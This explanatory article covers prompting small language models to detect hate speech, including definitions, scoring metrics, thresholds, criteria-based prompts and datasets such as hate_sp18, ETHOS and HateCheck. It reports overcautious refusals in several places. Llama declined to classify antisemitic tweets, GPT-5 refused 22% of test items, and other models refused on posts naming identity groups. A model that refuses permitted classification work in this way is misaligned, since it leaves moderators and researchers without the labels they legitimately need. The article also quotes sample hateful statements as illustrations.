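# Detecting hate speech by prompting small language models: how listed criteria perform, and where they fail on implicit hate and dog whistles

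## Hate speech, small language models and how detectors are scored

Hate speech detectors automatically sort posts, comments and messages into hateful and harmless ones. Online platforms use them to remove posts or flag them for human moderators, and social scientists use them to measure how much hate circulates and where. Early systems matched posts against lists of banned words. Later ones learned from thousands of hand-labelled posts, and whenever the rules changed, people had to label more posts and retrain the system. Language models that follow written instructions reduce this work, because a developer can describe hate speech in a paragraph and ask the model whether a post fits the description. The description often consists of criteria, which are conditions a post must meet, such as targeting a protected group, insulting or threatening it, and doing so in earnest rather than in a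 quotation. How much these criteria help, especially when the model is small, depends on how one defines hate speech and how one counts mistakes.

### What counts as hate speech

Hate speech is hostile expression aimed at people because of a protected characteristic. This is a group trait that the definition covers, such as race, religion, sex, disability or sexual orientation. Language that is only offensive lacks that link to a group. For example, "You are an idiot and your film reviews are rubbish" is only offensive, but "Women are too stupid to review films" is hate speech under most definitions because the insult is based on sex. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) treat hate speech as a subset of offensive language.

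Detectors easily confuse the two, since rude words are the most visible sign of both. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the streaming site Twitch's automatic filter, and found profanity in nearly 73% of the harmless posts that the filter wrongly caught from one test set. That test set already contains many swear words, so the figure is only suggestive.

Hate speech has no single agreed definition. According to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, international human rights law contains no universal definition, and the UN's working definition covers more than the incitement that the law prohibits. National laws also differ: *HatePRISM* (2025) surveyed countries and found that most have laws on hate speech but only 43% define its online form, while in the United States freedom of speech protects hate speech. According to the comparison in *xList-Hate*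 (2026), the official texts share two core elements, a protected group as the target and hostile content.

Definitions of hate speech differ in which groups they protect. The Council of Europe's *Combating Hate Speech* (2022), a recommendation to its member states, includes age and language. Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, includes caste and serious disease, and counts age only in combination with another protected characteristic. So "old people should lose the right to vote" is plausibly hate speech under the Council of Europe's definition but not under Meta's. Bulgaria reserved the right not to follow the Council of Europe's definition because its constitutional court had found the term "gender identity" incompatible with Bulgarian law.

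Definitions also change over time. An earlier version of Meta's policy listed "I despise" and "I can't stand" among the expressions of contempt that users could not direct at a protected group. The current list omits them, and the policy now explicitly permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. A post that violated the old policy may therefore be acceptable under the current one.

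Research datasets also lack a shared definition of hate speech. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, examined 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text and found that 17% report no definition, 53% borrow an existing one and 30% state their own. They doubt that a complete definition is possible, because they think every definition emphasises some aspects of hate and leaves out others. They recommend that researchers document their choices instead of seeking a final version. An earlier survey by Poletto and colleagues had called for shared frameworks. Under either approach, some of a detector's apparent mistakes will be disagreements between the definition in its prompt and the one the human labellers used.

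According to Wang and colleagues, past definitions of hate speech have tended to overlook antisemitic conspiracy theories because these often contain no slurs. Implicit hate is hostility toward a group conveyed through stereotype, irony or insinuation, without slurs or open insults. For example, "Since the family from that country moved in next door, I count my garden chairs every night" implies that people of a certain nationality steal, without mentioning theft.

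A dog whistle is an expression that sounds ordinary to most people but carries a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. The standard example is "cosmopolitan", which *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) discusses at length. Most listeners take it to mean "worldly", but some antisemites take it to mean "Jewish", and a speaker who is challenged can always claim to have meant "worldly".

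### Why use a small model

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Here, a small language model is one that has roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer and runs on one graphics card. There is no official cutoff. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) also sets it at about 10 billion, *Less Is More* (2026) sets it at 3 billion, and one of the surveys cited in *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) goes up to about 30 billion. Well-known families include Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi. Some of their models have under 4 billion parameters and can run on a phone or a laptop.

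The usual reason to choose a small language model is cost. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that serving a model of 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. The saving matters in moderation because a platform earns very little on each post and has to check all of them. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a 9-billion-parameter moderation model that takes the written content policy in its prompt and fits on a single consumer graphics card. It matches or beats much larger models across seven kinds of harmful content, but it was specially trained to follow policies, so its results do not carry over to an ordinary small model given the same text. It may also be too slow to filter posts in real time. The paper puts the limit for that at 100 milliseconds and says only that the model answers in under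 200 on a data-centre card.

Privacy is the other reason to use a small model. Posts under review can contain names, threats and details of people's health or religion. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that sending such material to an outside provider raises questions under European data protection law. Running the model on the organisation's own machine avoids this transfer. The organisation can also archive the exact model and rerun it years later, whereas a hosted model may change or be withdrawn. Running a model locally doesn't guarantee privacy, though. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) notes that logs, unsecured disks and software that reports usage data can still leak what the model reads.

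Developers commonly use a model to detect hate speech in three ways. In zero-shot prompting, they give it only instructions, for instance a definition, a post and a request to answer yes or no. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled example posts to the prompt. Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself by training its weights further on labelled posts, usually hundreds or thousands of them.

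*SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) shows how much fine-tuning can help. It tested how well models could predict which comments moderators had removed from 15 Reddit communities. After fine-tuning on 8,000 comments per community, three fairly small models averaged between 72.5% and 77.9% accuracy. GPT-4o, a far larger model that was given only the community's rules and no examples, averaged 65.8%. Moderators remove comments for many reasons besides hate, and the best of the three, Mistral NeMo, has about 12 billion parameters, slightly over the cutoff given above. The study also compares small models that were fine-tuned with a large one that was not, so it doesn't show how well a small model performs with only a prompt.

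### Counting right and wrong answers

In an invented example, a test set holds 200 posts, of which 40 are hateful and 160 harmless. A detector flags 60 posts, 30 of them hateful. It has therefore missed 10 hateful posts, wrongly flagged 30 harmless ones and correctly left the other 130 unflagged.

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful: 30 of 60, or 0.50.
- Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector catches: 30 of 40, or 0.75.
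- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags: 30 of 160, or 18.75%.
- Accuracy is the share of all posts that it gets right: 160 of 200, or 80%.

An F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, so it falls closer to the lower of the two. The hateful class has an F1 of 0.60. For the harmless class, precision is 130/140 (130 of the 140 unflagged posts are harmless) and recall is 130/160, which gives an F1 of about 0.87. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, here about 0.73, and it counts both classes equally even if one is rare.

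Accuracy can be high even when a detector misses every hateful post. A detector that flags nothing gets 160 of the 200 posts right, so it also reaches 80% accuracy, though its macro F1 is only 0.44. Google's machine-learning course gives a similar example with 100 tumours, nine of them malignant. A model that finds one malignant tumour and wrongly flags one benign tumour has 91% accuracy, the same as a model that calls every tumour benign.

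Precision depends heavily on how common hate is. Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of comments in popular Reddit communities are antisocial. If 5% of 10,000 comments were hateful and the invented detector kept the same recall and false positive rate, it would catch 375 hateful comments and wrongly flag about 1,780 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 0.50 to about 0.17. Over-flagging means labeling harmless posts as hateful, for example because they mention a minority group. A rate of over-flagging that looks tolerable on a test set can overwhelm moderators when the detector is in use.

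### A moved threshold or better separation

Most detectors can produce a score as well as a label. With a prompted language model, the score can be the probability that the model assigns to answering "yes". The developer then chooses a threshold that turns scores into labels. In *ALTO* (2026), researchers testing detectors of online gender-based violence had to convert toxicity scores between 0 and 1 into yes-or-no labels for Arabic text. They compared thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 by F1 and chose 0.2, well below the 0.5 one might assume.

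AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a random hateful post gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on any threshold. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, as Google's *Classification* lesson explains in detail. Changing the threshold moves a detector to a different point on the same curve, while raising the curve requires changing how the model scores posts.

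The table continues the invented example. Each row is a detector's result on the same 200 posts.

| Detector | Posts flagged | Of which hateful | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0% | 80% | 0.44 |
| Original | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 18.75% | 80% | 0.73 |
| Original, stricter threshold | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 6.25% | 85% | 0.74 |
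| Better separation | 45 | 35 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 6.25% | 92.5% | 0.89 |

The stricter threshold makes the detector flag fewer posts, both hateful and harmless. False alarms fall by two thirds, and precision, accuracy and, slightly, macro F1 rise, but the detector also misses a third of the hateful posts it used to catch. It is no better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. The detector in the last row is better at this, because it catches 35 hateful posts instead of 20 at the same false positive rate as the stricter one.

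This gives a simple test for published results. If recall rises while the false positive rate falls, a change in threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because no single curve contains both points. If the two rates rise or fall together, a change in threshold may well be the whole explanation, and checking this requires the AUC or a comparison at equal false positive rates. An AUC computed only from yes-or-no answers does not help, because it is the average of recall and the share of harmless posts not flagged. It would drop from 0.78 to 0.72 between the second and third rows, although the underlying scores are identical.

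The share of hateful posts in a test set can change which threshold scores better. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of models that judge earthquake-style building damage from images, warns that where a benchmark holds many positive cases, a looser threshold can raise recall, accuracy and macro F1 even when discrimination stays the same or gets worse. HateCheck, a widely used suite of constructed test cases, is about 68% hateful. The stricter threshold looked better on the first test set. But if 136 of the 200 invented posts were hateful and the detector's rates stayed as they are in the table, the stricter threshold would score 64% accuracy and 0.64 macro F1, against 77% and 0.75 for the original.

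Zhan and colleagues' Reddit experiment illustrates this ambiguity. The fine-tuned small models beat the large models on recall by 22% but trailed them on precision by 8%. That pattern alone could mean only that the small models flag comments more readily. But Zhan and colleagues also compared AUC in two of the communities, on test sets where moderators had removed only 1%, 5% or 10% of the comments, and the best small model beat GPT-4o. So part of the lead came from better separating removed comments from the rest. They chose AUC because it is less sensitive than other scores to class balance. Google recommends it for roughly balanced data, which is a fair caution because AUC can stay high while precision on a rare class is very poor.

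A single change can also shift the threshold and change the AUC at the same time. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gave trivia questions to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Cacioli expected temperature to affect only the threshold. Raising it did shift the threshold, but it also raised the AUC of the models' confidence scores by 0.07 to 0.15. Meanwhile, the share of correct answers fell, in one case from 59% to 34%. Rewriting a prompt could plausibly have the same mixed effect on a hate speech detector.

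The remedy is to hold one rate fixed and compare the other. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026), a study of models that match records of the same company, correct and false matches both rose while AUC barely changed, a sign that the threshold had shifted. The researchers then reset the threshold on one part of the data to keep false matches at their old level, and measured recall on the rest.

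## Writing the criteria and the prompt

Most definitions of hate speech are one long sentence, and people who accept the same definition can still disagree about whether a post qualifies. Splitting the definition into criteria helps even before the developer runs the prompt, because they have to decide questions that the definition left open, such as whether men count as a protected group or whether insulting one person is enough.

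### Two ways to take a definition apart

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, draw on law and social science to propose five criteria. They offer no definition of their own, only a list of what anyone writing one has to settle:

1. Target groups: which characteristics count, such as race, religion or disability.
2. Dominance: whether attacks on dominant groups count too, meaning groups that carry no stigma and that a society's institutions generally favour.
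3. Speaker: whether it matters who wrote the text.
4. Type of reference: how the text points to the group, through a stereotype, a slur or a group characteristic, which can simply be the group's name.
5. Possible consequences: what the words could bring about, such as violence, hatred, discrimination or an insult to the group.

Some options are "standard", meaning that most definitions and laws share them. Incitement to violence and to hatred are standard, while incitement to discrimination and group insult are optional. The speaker criterion has no standard options, because researchers usually have only the text. The type of reference is the only criterion that every definition must include, because a text needs at least one of the three kinds of reference to tie the abuse to a group.

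Khurana and colleagues apply the method to Dutch criminal law by turning it into questions for people labelling posts already identified as abusive. The labellers first check whether the target belongs to a group that the law covers, defined by race, religion or philosophy of life, gender, hetero- or homosexuality, or disability. They are told that dominant groups count. They then look for a stereotype, group characteristic or slur. If either answer is no, they label the post "not hate speech". Otherwise, a post that incites violence, hatred or discrimination is hate speech. A post that only insults the group is also hate speech unless the characteristic is gender, so the same insult counts if it targets followers of a religion but not if it targets women. Finally, the labellers note whether the speaker is a politician or an artist at work, since Dutch law gives both more leeway, and leave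 judges to decide how this affects the case.

A definition for a narrower purpose can be much shorter. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applies the five criteria to an imagined dataset about sexual orientation. The resulting definition excludes dominant groups, ignores the speaker, and requires a stereotype, group characteristic or slur together with an insult or incitement. A racist post would not count as hate speech in that dataset. This is acceptable unless someone later uses the dataset to test a general detector.

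Melis and colleagues instead started from 20 existing definitions, from research papers, platforms, official documents and two chatbots, and extracted 14 elements in three layers.

| Layer | Elements |
|---|---|
| Foundational (4) | Form of communication; target; problematic content; addressed attributes |
| Extensive (4) | Fuller descriptions of the form, the target and the problematic content; a list of the addressed attributes |
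| Accessory (6) | Effects on society; effects on individuals; exceptions; implicit hate; examples; references to laws |

The base definition combines the four foundational elements. It defines hate speech as "any kind of content" (form) that conveys "malevolent intentions" (problematic content) toward "a group or an individual" (target), motivated by "inherent characteristics" that people attribute to the group (addressed attributes). The addressed attributes separate hate speech from language that is only offensive.

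Melis and colleagues advise against making "protected group" the defining term, because a reader then needs a second definition to understand the first. They treat the list of characteristics as optional, but without a list a model has to decide whether poverty or a regional accent is an "inherent characteristic". A list therefore seems safer for a small model, though the one that Melis and colleagues wrote ends with "or other characteristics", which leaves the model with the same decision.

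The two frameworks only partly overlap. Melis and colleagues have no element for dominance or for the speaker, and Khurana and colleagues have no separate criterion for exceptions. Of the 20 source definitions tallied, only Facebook's contains any exceptions. The exception that Melis and colleagues wrote for their prompts covers attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions, but not posts that quote hate to condemn it.

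### Target, insult, threat and context

A prompt for a small model can sort all of this into four families of criteria.

The target family defines who can be a victim, and the list of groups depends on the detector's purpose. For instance, a detector that supports Belgian law would include groups defined by language, while one for the Netherlands would not. Khurana and colleagues describe three options for dominant groups: leave them out, treat them like any other group, or include them under stricter conditions, so that a call for violence against them counts but a call for discrimination does not.

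The target family also has to cover attacks on one person. Khurana and colleagues compare "They should lock you up!" with the same sentence ending in a slur. Only the second is hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group, because only the slur connects the threat to the group. The fuller target element of Melis and colleagues also covers people whom the writer mistakenly believes to be group members. Another distinction is between people and ideas. Dutch law protects believers but leaves ample room for attacks on religions. Khurana and colleagues doubt that this distinction always makes sense, because a hashtag like #BanIslam nominally concerns a religion but can clearly harm Muslims.

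The insult family covers slurs, stereotypes and dehumanisation, which means describing people as animals, dirt or disease. Slurs are the easiest to write a rule for. A rule for stereotypes needs a minimum level of severity. Khurana and colleagues contrast a remark that women have a horrible sense of fashion, which is merely unkind, with the claim that female comedians aren't funny. The second claim may do little harm when it comes from someone with few followers, but it can damage careers when the president of a comedians' union makes it. A detector that sees only the text cannot tell the two speakers apart, so the developer has to choose one treatment for both.

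The threat family covers violence, exclusion and incitement. Khurana and colleagues note that even criminal law does not require proof of an actual effect, only that the words are liable to cause one. The *xList-Hate* checklist asks a model ten separate questions about each post and distinguishes wishing harm on a group from encouraging others to inflict it. Severity also matters. "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both call for violence, and a prompt that mentions only "violence" does not distinguish between them.

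The context family covers posts that contain hateful words without endorsing them, through quotation, satire, counter-speech (which repeats hate to condemn it) or in-group use, where members of a group reclaim a slur. Definitions omit this family more often than any other, and small models do badly without it. In *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a Delft bachelor's thesis, Dragomir (2026) gave Llama 3 8B a basic definition with no context clause, and the model correctly classified only 3% of the counter-speech posts that quote hate. A definition based on Reddit's policy, which mentions context, raised this to 34%, but the model still flagged about two thirds of these harmless posts.

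In-group use is the hardest exemption to write, because the text seldom shows who is speaking. One definition in Bunovska's thesis *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations* (2026) exempts people who use a slur for their own group, but not when the speaker's membership is unknown. The model then doesn't have to guess who is speaking, but it flags some reclaimed slurs. Meta's policy similarly allows slurs that people use to condemn hate or describe themselves when the intention is clear, and Meta may remove the post when it isn't.

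### How one choice changes the label

Bunovska compared six definitions, including the hate speech laws of Bulgaria and Croatia and Reddit's policy. Three annotators broke each definition into the five criteria of Khurana and colleagues, and Bunovska then relabelled the same test cases under each definition. To be labelled hate speech, a post had to meet every criterion the definition specified. Criteria it didn't mention had no effect on the label.

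The Bulgarian law covers race, nationality, ethnic origin and religion. The Croatian law also names gender, sexual orientation, gender identity and disability, and ends its list with "any other characteristics". The Reddit policy also covers gender, but describes those it protects as "marginalized or vulnerable groups".

"I hate women" is hate speech under the Croatian law and the Reddit policy, but not under the Bulgarian law, because its list omits gender. "Men are the absolute worst" is not hate speech under the Bulgarian law for the same reason, or under the Reddit policy, because the annotators treated men as a dominant group. It is hate speech under the Croatian law, which covers gender and makes no exception for dominant groups.

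These choices affect a large share of the cases. Bunovska used an extended version of HateCheck with 3,634 cases, which leaves out deliberately misspelled posts and adds attacks on men and on white people. The accuracy, recall and false positive rates in the thesis imply that about 28% of the cases are hateful under the Bulgarian law, 50% under the Reddit policy and 63% under the Croatian law. A detector that followed the Croatian law perfectly would flag nearly half of the posts that are not hateful under the Bulgarian law.

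Turning a law into criteria also involves interpretation. The Croatian text refers to inciting violence or hatred and does not mention insults, but under the annotators' breakdown an insult to a group is enough, and a court might disagree. A developer who works from a law should have a lawyer check the criteria, because a model will apply a mistaken one to every post.

Bunovska put the full text of the laws into the prompts, including details irrelevant to the label, such as prison terms and, for Bulgaria, fines. This did no obvious harm. The two models, each with about 3 billion parameters, mostly performed better with the laws and the Reddit policy than with definitions built from the five criteria. Tidy criteria are easier for people to check, but that alone does not make them better instructions for a model.

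### An example prompt

The prompt below contains all four families. It is an illustration, and its wording has not gone through any published test.

> You are checking posts for a moderation team. Decide whether the post at the end is hate speech under the rules below. You only judge the post. Do not continue it or write a new one.
>
> TARGET: The post attacks a group, or attacks a person because they belong to the group or seem to. The group shares a race, colour, ethnicity, nationality, religion, caste, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation or disability. Majority groups count. Governments, organisations and ideas do not.
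>
> INSULT: The post uses a slur for the group, claims that its members in general are bad, stupid or inferior, or compares them to animals, dirt or disease.
>
> THREAT: The post threatens the target or wishes it physical harm, calls for keeping its members out of a place, a job or a right, or urges other people to hate or harm them.
>
> CONTEXT: The writer means the hostility. This rule fails if the writer quotes hostile words to report or condemn them, clearly mocks them through satire, or clearly belongs to the group and uses its own reclaimed word. Calling something a joke is not satire.
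>
> The post is hate speech if it meets TARGET, meets INSULT or THREAT or both, and meets CONTEXT. Otherwise it is not hate speech.
>
> Post: [text of the post]
>
> Is this post hate speech? Answer with one word, Yes or No.

The last rule matters as much as the four before it, because without an instruction for combining the criteria, the prompt doesn't specify whether a post must meet all of them or only one. The developer still has to fit the prompt's layout to the model. For Qwen, Bunovska placed the definition in the system message, the part of the input that sets a model's role. For Flan-T5, an older Google model trained mostly on question-and-answer tasks, Bunovska put it inside the question.

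The three invented posts below concern Ruritania, a fictional country.

- Post A: "Ruritanians are lazy. Landlords should stop renting to them."
- Post B: "My Ruritanian neighbour is an idiot. He has blocked my drive again."
- Post C: "A man on the bus told me Ruritanians are lazy. My Ruritanian nurse had just worked a double shift. What nonsense."

| Criterion | Post A | Post B | Post C |
|---|---|---|---|
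| Target | Met: nationality | Not met: the complaint is about parking | Met, in the man's remark |
| Insult | Met: a stereotype | Not met: "idiot" refers to one man | Met, in the man's remark |
| Threat | Met: exclusion from housing | Not met | Not met |
| Context | Met: the writer means it | Met: the writer means it | Not met: the writer rejects the remark |
| Label | Yes | No | No |

The stereotype in Post A is enough to make it hate speech, even without the second sentence. Post C repeats the stereotype almost word for word, so a model that ignores how the words are used will flag it.

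Post B is the most borderline case. The writer didn't need to mention the neighbour's nationality, and some labellers would read the mention as a hint. One definition that Melis and colleagues collected, from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, gives extra weight to cases where the group is "unnecessarily labeled". Under that wording, Post B could get the opposite label. A developer who wants that result would have to add a sentence to the target rule.

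### Refusals, hedges and broken formats

Even a careful prompt may not produce a label. xList-Hate reports two kinds of failure, most often in smaller models. The model may refuse to answer because the hateful content triggers its safety training, or it may give a relevant explanation without a label that a program can read.

Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, counted such failures. They gave eight open models about 11,300 tweets under five different prompts. Each response was to contain free text, then a summary, then the label Yes or No. The researchers put the label last because earlier work by Tam and colleagues had found that strict output formats lower performance. They sorted the responses into three groups:

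- Valid responses ended in Yes or No.
- Indeterminate responses ended in another label, such as "Potentially" or "Ambiguous".
- Failures were refusals, or responses that ran past a limit of 2,048 tokens. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time.

Four of the eight models often gave invalid responses. Across the five prompts, 15.3% of responses were invalid for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, 5% for QwQ 32B, 3.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6% for the 27-billion version of Gemma. The Gemma models mostly hedged, and QwQ repeated itself until it hit the output limit. Llama often refused because it misread the task as a request to write antisemitic posts. In one case it responded that it could not create content that might promote antisemitism, although the prompt had asked only for a classification.

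Size does not explain this pattern, since an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model was not among the four. Melis and colleagues found that an earlier 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused so often that they had to force its output into a fixed format. Developers therefore have to measure the refusal rate with the exact model version and prompt they plan to use.

Large models also refuse some items. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate in posts that combine text and images, GPT-5 refused 22% of the test items. That share fell to 6.5% under a framework that presented the task as judging existing content. The framework changed more than the wording, so the new framing may not account for the whole drop.

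Patel and colleagues got a similar effect from a longer prompt, which they call Guided-CoT. It takes the model through five steps before the label:

1. Break the post into parts and explain what each one conveys.
2. Identify sarcasm, criticism, quotation, news reporting, coded language or ambiguous phrasing.
3. Check whether the author promotes antisemitism or raises awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the definition and its examples.
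5. Decide whether the author's stance is favourable to Jews.

With this prompt, Llama's refusal rate fell to 0.07% and the Gemma models hedged less, probably because the steps make it clear that the task is analysis. The prompt also improved classification. When the researchers removed one step at a time, they found that steps 2, 3 and 5, which all concern context, were the most useful. Most models did slightly better without step 4, a reminder to check the definition already in the prompt.

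The guided prompt makes the model write more. Llama averaged 54 tokens per post when the prompt had only the definition and its examples, and 483 when the five steps were added. Writing about nine times as much text could cancel much of the saving from using a small model.

### What to do with posts that get no label

Dropping these posts from the evaluation is easiest, but it can distort the results. Suppose 40 posts in a test set are hateful, and the model refuses 8 of them and catches 24 of the other 32. Recall is 0.75 if the refused posts are dropped and 0.60 if they count as missed. Patel and colleagues needed posts on which all eight models had given valid responses, which left 8,555 posts for one comparison, about three quarters of the total.

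Refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly across posts. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on rewriting hateful posts in a harmless form. Classification is a different task, but it may trigger similar refusals. Refusal rates were highest on HateXplain, a dataset whose posts name many identity groups. Mixtral refused 32.5% of those posts, compared with 3.7% on a dataset with fewer identity terms. If classifiers behave the same way, dropping refusals from an evaluation removes the posts that matter most. At a minimum, an evaluation should report how many posts received no label.

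One way to get a label for every post is to allow only a one-token answer. Bunovska restricted the models to the tokens 1 and 0 and switched off random sampling, so each model returned whichever digit it gave the higher probability. This prevents refusals and keeps costs as low as possible. But the model can't work through the criteria before answering, and a post it would have refused to label gets a label that looks like any other.

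Another way to get a valid answer is to run the prompt again. A retry only helps if the model's output is partly random, because a model that always picks its most probable token gives the same refusal every time. Patel and colleagues ran each prompt 30 times per post with moderate randomness and took the majority vote as the label. Every post received at least one valid answer. Thirty runs per post are practical in a study but hardly in live moderation. Retrying only the failed posts a few times would take less computation, but Patel and colleagues do not report how many posts would get a valid answer within two or three attempts.

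The xList-Hate researchers instead force a choice by comparing probabilities. When a response contains no readable answer, their program keeps the text that the model has written, adds the tag that should open the answer, and looks up how probable "Yes" and "No" are as the next token:

answer = the y in {Yes, No} with the highest log P(y | prompt, model's text, opening tag)

The same two probabilities also yield a score between 0 and 1:

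score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose P(Yes) is 0.05 and P(No) is 0.20. The forced answer is No, and the score is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 0.20. Thresholds and AUC both need this score, so it makes sense to record it for every post, including those the model answered normally. The program should also add up the probabilities of each answer's variants, such as "Yes" and "yes", because they are different tokens.

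The score doesn't show how much probability went to other words. In this example, "Yes" and "No" together have only a quarter of the probability, and the rest might belong to the opening words of a refusal. A forced label also depends on the text before it. If the model has just written that it cannot engage with hateful content, that sentence may make "Yes" more likely whatever the post contains. Developers can check for this by measuring accuracy on the forced labels separately.

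| Method | Refusals | Cost per post | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permitted token | Cannot occur | One token | No room for reasoning |
| Reasoning, then a label | Can still occur | Up to hundreds of tokens | Hedged or unreadable labels |
| Retries | Fewer with each attempt | Grows with each attempt | Needs random output, so labels can vary |
| Comparing probabilities | Always end in a label | One extra token | Some labels are close to guesses |

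A developer can also combine these methods by letting the model reason briefly and then comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This gives the model room to apply the criteria and still gives every post a score. It requires access to token probabilities, which programs that run open models locally generally provide but some hosted services do not.

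## Choosing test data: hate_sp18, ETHOS and HateCheck

Three public, labelled English datasets are common choices for testing a hate speech prompt. hate_sp18 consists of sentences from a white-supremacist forum, where hostile talk about race is routine and a detector has to pick out the actual attacks. ETHOS consists of YouTube and Reddit comments. HateCheck consists of short sentences that researchers wrote to find out which kinds of post a detector gets wrong. *xList-Hate* used hate_sp18 for both training and testing, and the other two only for testing.

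| | hate_sp18 | ETHOS | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Stormfront forum, 2002–2017 | YouTube and Reddit | The researchers' own sentences |
| Published | 2018 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Unit | One sentence | One comment | One short text, about nine words |
| Size | 9,916 | 998 | 3,728 |
| Share hateful | 11% | About 43% | 69% |

### hate_sp18: sentences from Stormfront

The name hate_sp18 is short for hate_speech18, the name software libraries use for the dataset. De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) presented it in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, the paper cited in its Hugging Face entry. They sampled posts evenly across users and 22 sub-forums of Stormfront, removed the non-English ones and split the rest into sentences. Annotators labelled 10,568 sentences. After the researchers dropped those with fewer than 3 or more than 50 words, 9,916 remained, of which 1,119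 were hateful and 8,537 were not.

In hate_sp18, a sentence counted as hateful if it was a deliberate attack, directed at a specific group, and motivated by aspects of the group's identity. A request for downloadable National Socialist speeches isn't hateful under this definition because it attacks nobody. A sentence whose writer professes to hate the comedian Chris Rock isn't either, because it targets one person, although De Gibert and colleagues assume that the writer hates him for his skin colour. The example prompt in the previous section covers attacks on a person because of their group, so some answers that are correct under the prompt will contradict the hate_sp18 labels.

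Another 168 sentences have the label RELATION, because they are hateful only when read with neighbouring sentences. In one example, a user mentions two Black men holding hands, adds "That's Great!" and then remarks that these two won't be having children. Together, the three sentences mean that the user is glad fewer Black children will be born. De Gibert and colleagues left RELATION sentences out of their experiments. Tests that give a detector one sentence at a time should also leave them out, because the detector never sees the neighbouring sentences. The remaining 92 sentences were not in English or had too little content to judge.

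Context also affected the ordinary labels. The annotators saw the whole post and could call up earlier posts in the thread. They did so for 22.7% of the sentences they labelled hateful and 8% of the others, usually to look up slang or to find out who an insult was aimed at. One hateful sentence complains that "they" now need to feed, educate and police themselves. In the thread, "they" are people of African origin, but on its own the sentence could be about anyone. De Gibert and colleagues' best classifier was five points less accurate when the data included sentences that had required extra context.

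Studies differ in how much of the set they use. De Gibert and colleagues combined all 1,119 hateful sentences with an equal number of randomly chosen harmless ones. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) used the full, unbalanced set, with 1,998 sentences for testing. Its splits contain 1,427 hateful sentences, more than the original paper's count, even with the RELATION sentences added. TensorFlow's listing for *hate_speech18* gives a third total for the whole set, 10,944 sentences in a single split, so anyone loading the data from there has to set aside a test portion.

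Precision depends on how common hate is, so scores on the full and balanced sets differ considerably. The invented detector from the first section would have a precision of 0.80 and a macro F1 of 0.78 on a balanced sample, but 0.34 and 0.68 on the full set. Two scores on hate_sp18 are comparable only if both studies used the same version.

### ETHOS: comments from YouTube and Reddit

Mollas, Chrysopoulou and colleagues (2020) built *ETHOS* from YouTube and Reddit comments. The YouTube comments came through Hatebusters, a website whose volunteers report hateful comments. The Reddit comments came from an archive. They date from October 2017 or earlier and were posted in communities such as Incels, The_Donald and RoastMe (where users ask others to insult them).

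To build ETHOS, the researchers scored each new batch of comments with a simple classifier and mostly picked those it gave a 40% to 60% probability of being hateful. They added a few from both extremes to catch gross errors, and kept the comments that helped to balance the set. ETHOS therefore overrepresents comments that an older kind of classifier was unsure about, which may or may not be hard for a language model. The mix of comments also doesn't resemble any real comment section, so precision on ETHOS is a poor guide to precision in use.

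Crowdworkers, usually five per comment, then decided whether each comment contained hate speech, producing a file of 998 comments with yes-or-no labels. A second file covers 433 hateful comments and records whether each incites violence, whether it targets an individual or a group, and which of six characteristics it attacks. The six categories are small, ranging from 53 comments about disability to 86 about gender.

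Each ETHOS label is the share of annotators who voted yes. Mollas and colleagues count a comment as hateful if the share is at least 0.5, and *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (2022) also rounds at 0.5. A comment that split the annotators three to two then counts the same as a unanimous one. Since the file keeps the shares, a developer can score split and unanimous comments separately and worry less about mistakes on the split ones.

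Mollas and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, a simple older type of classifier, on ETHOS and tested it on 24,783 tweets from another dataset. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless posts, was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Training on the tweets and testing on ETHOS gave a lower score. They counted the similar results in favour of ETHOS, since the tweet dataset is 24 times larger. But both scores are close to chance, so training on either dataset helped little in classifying the other.

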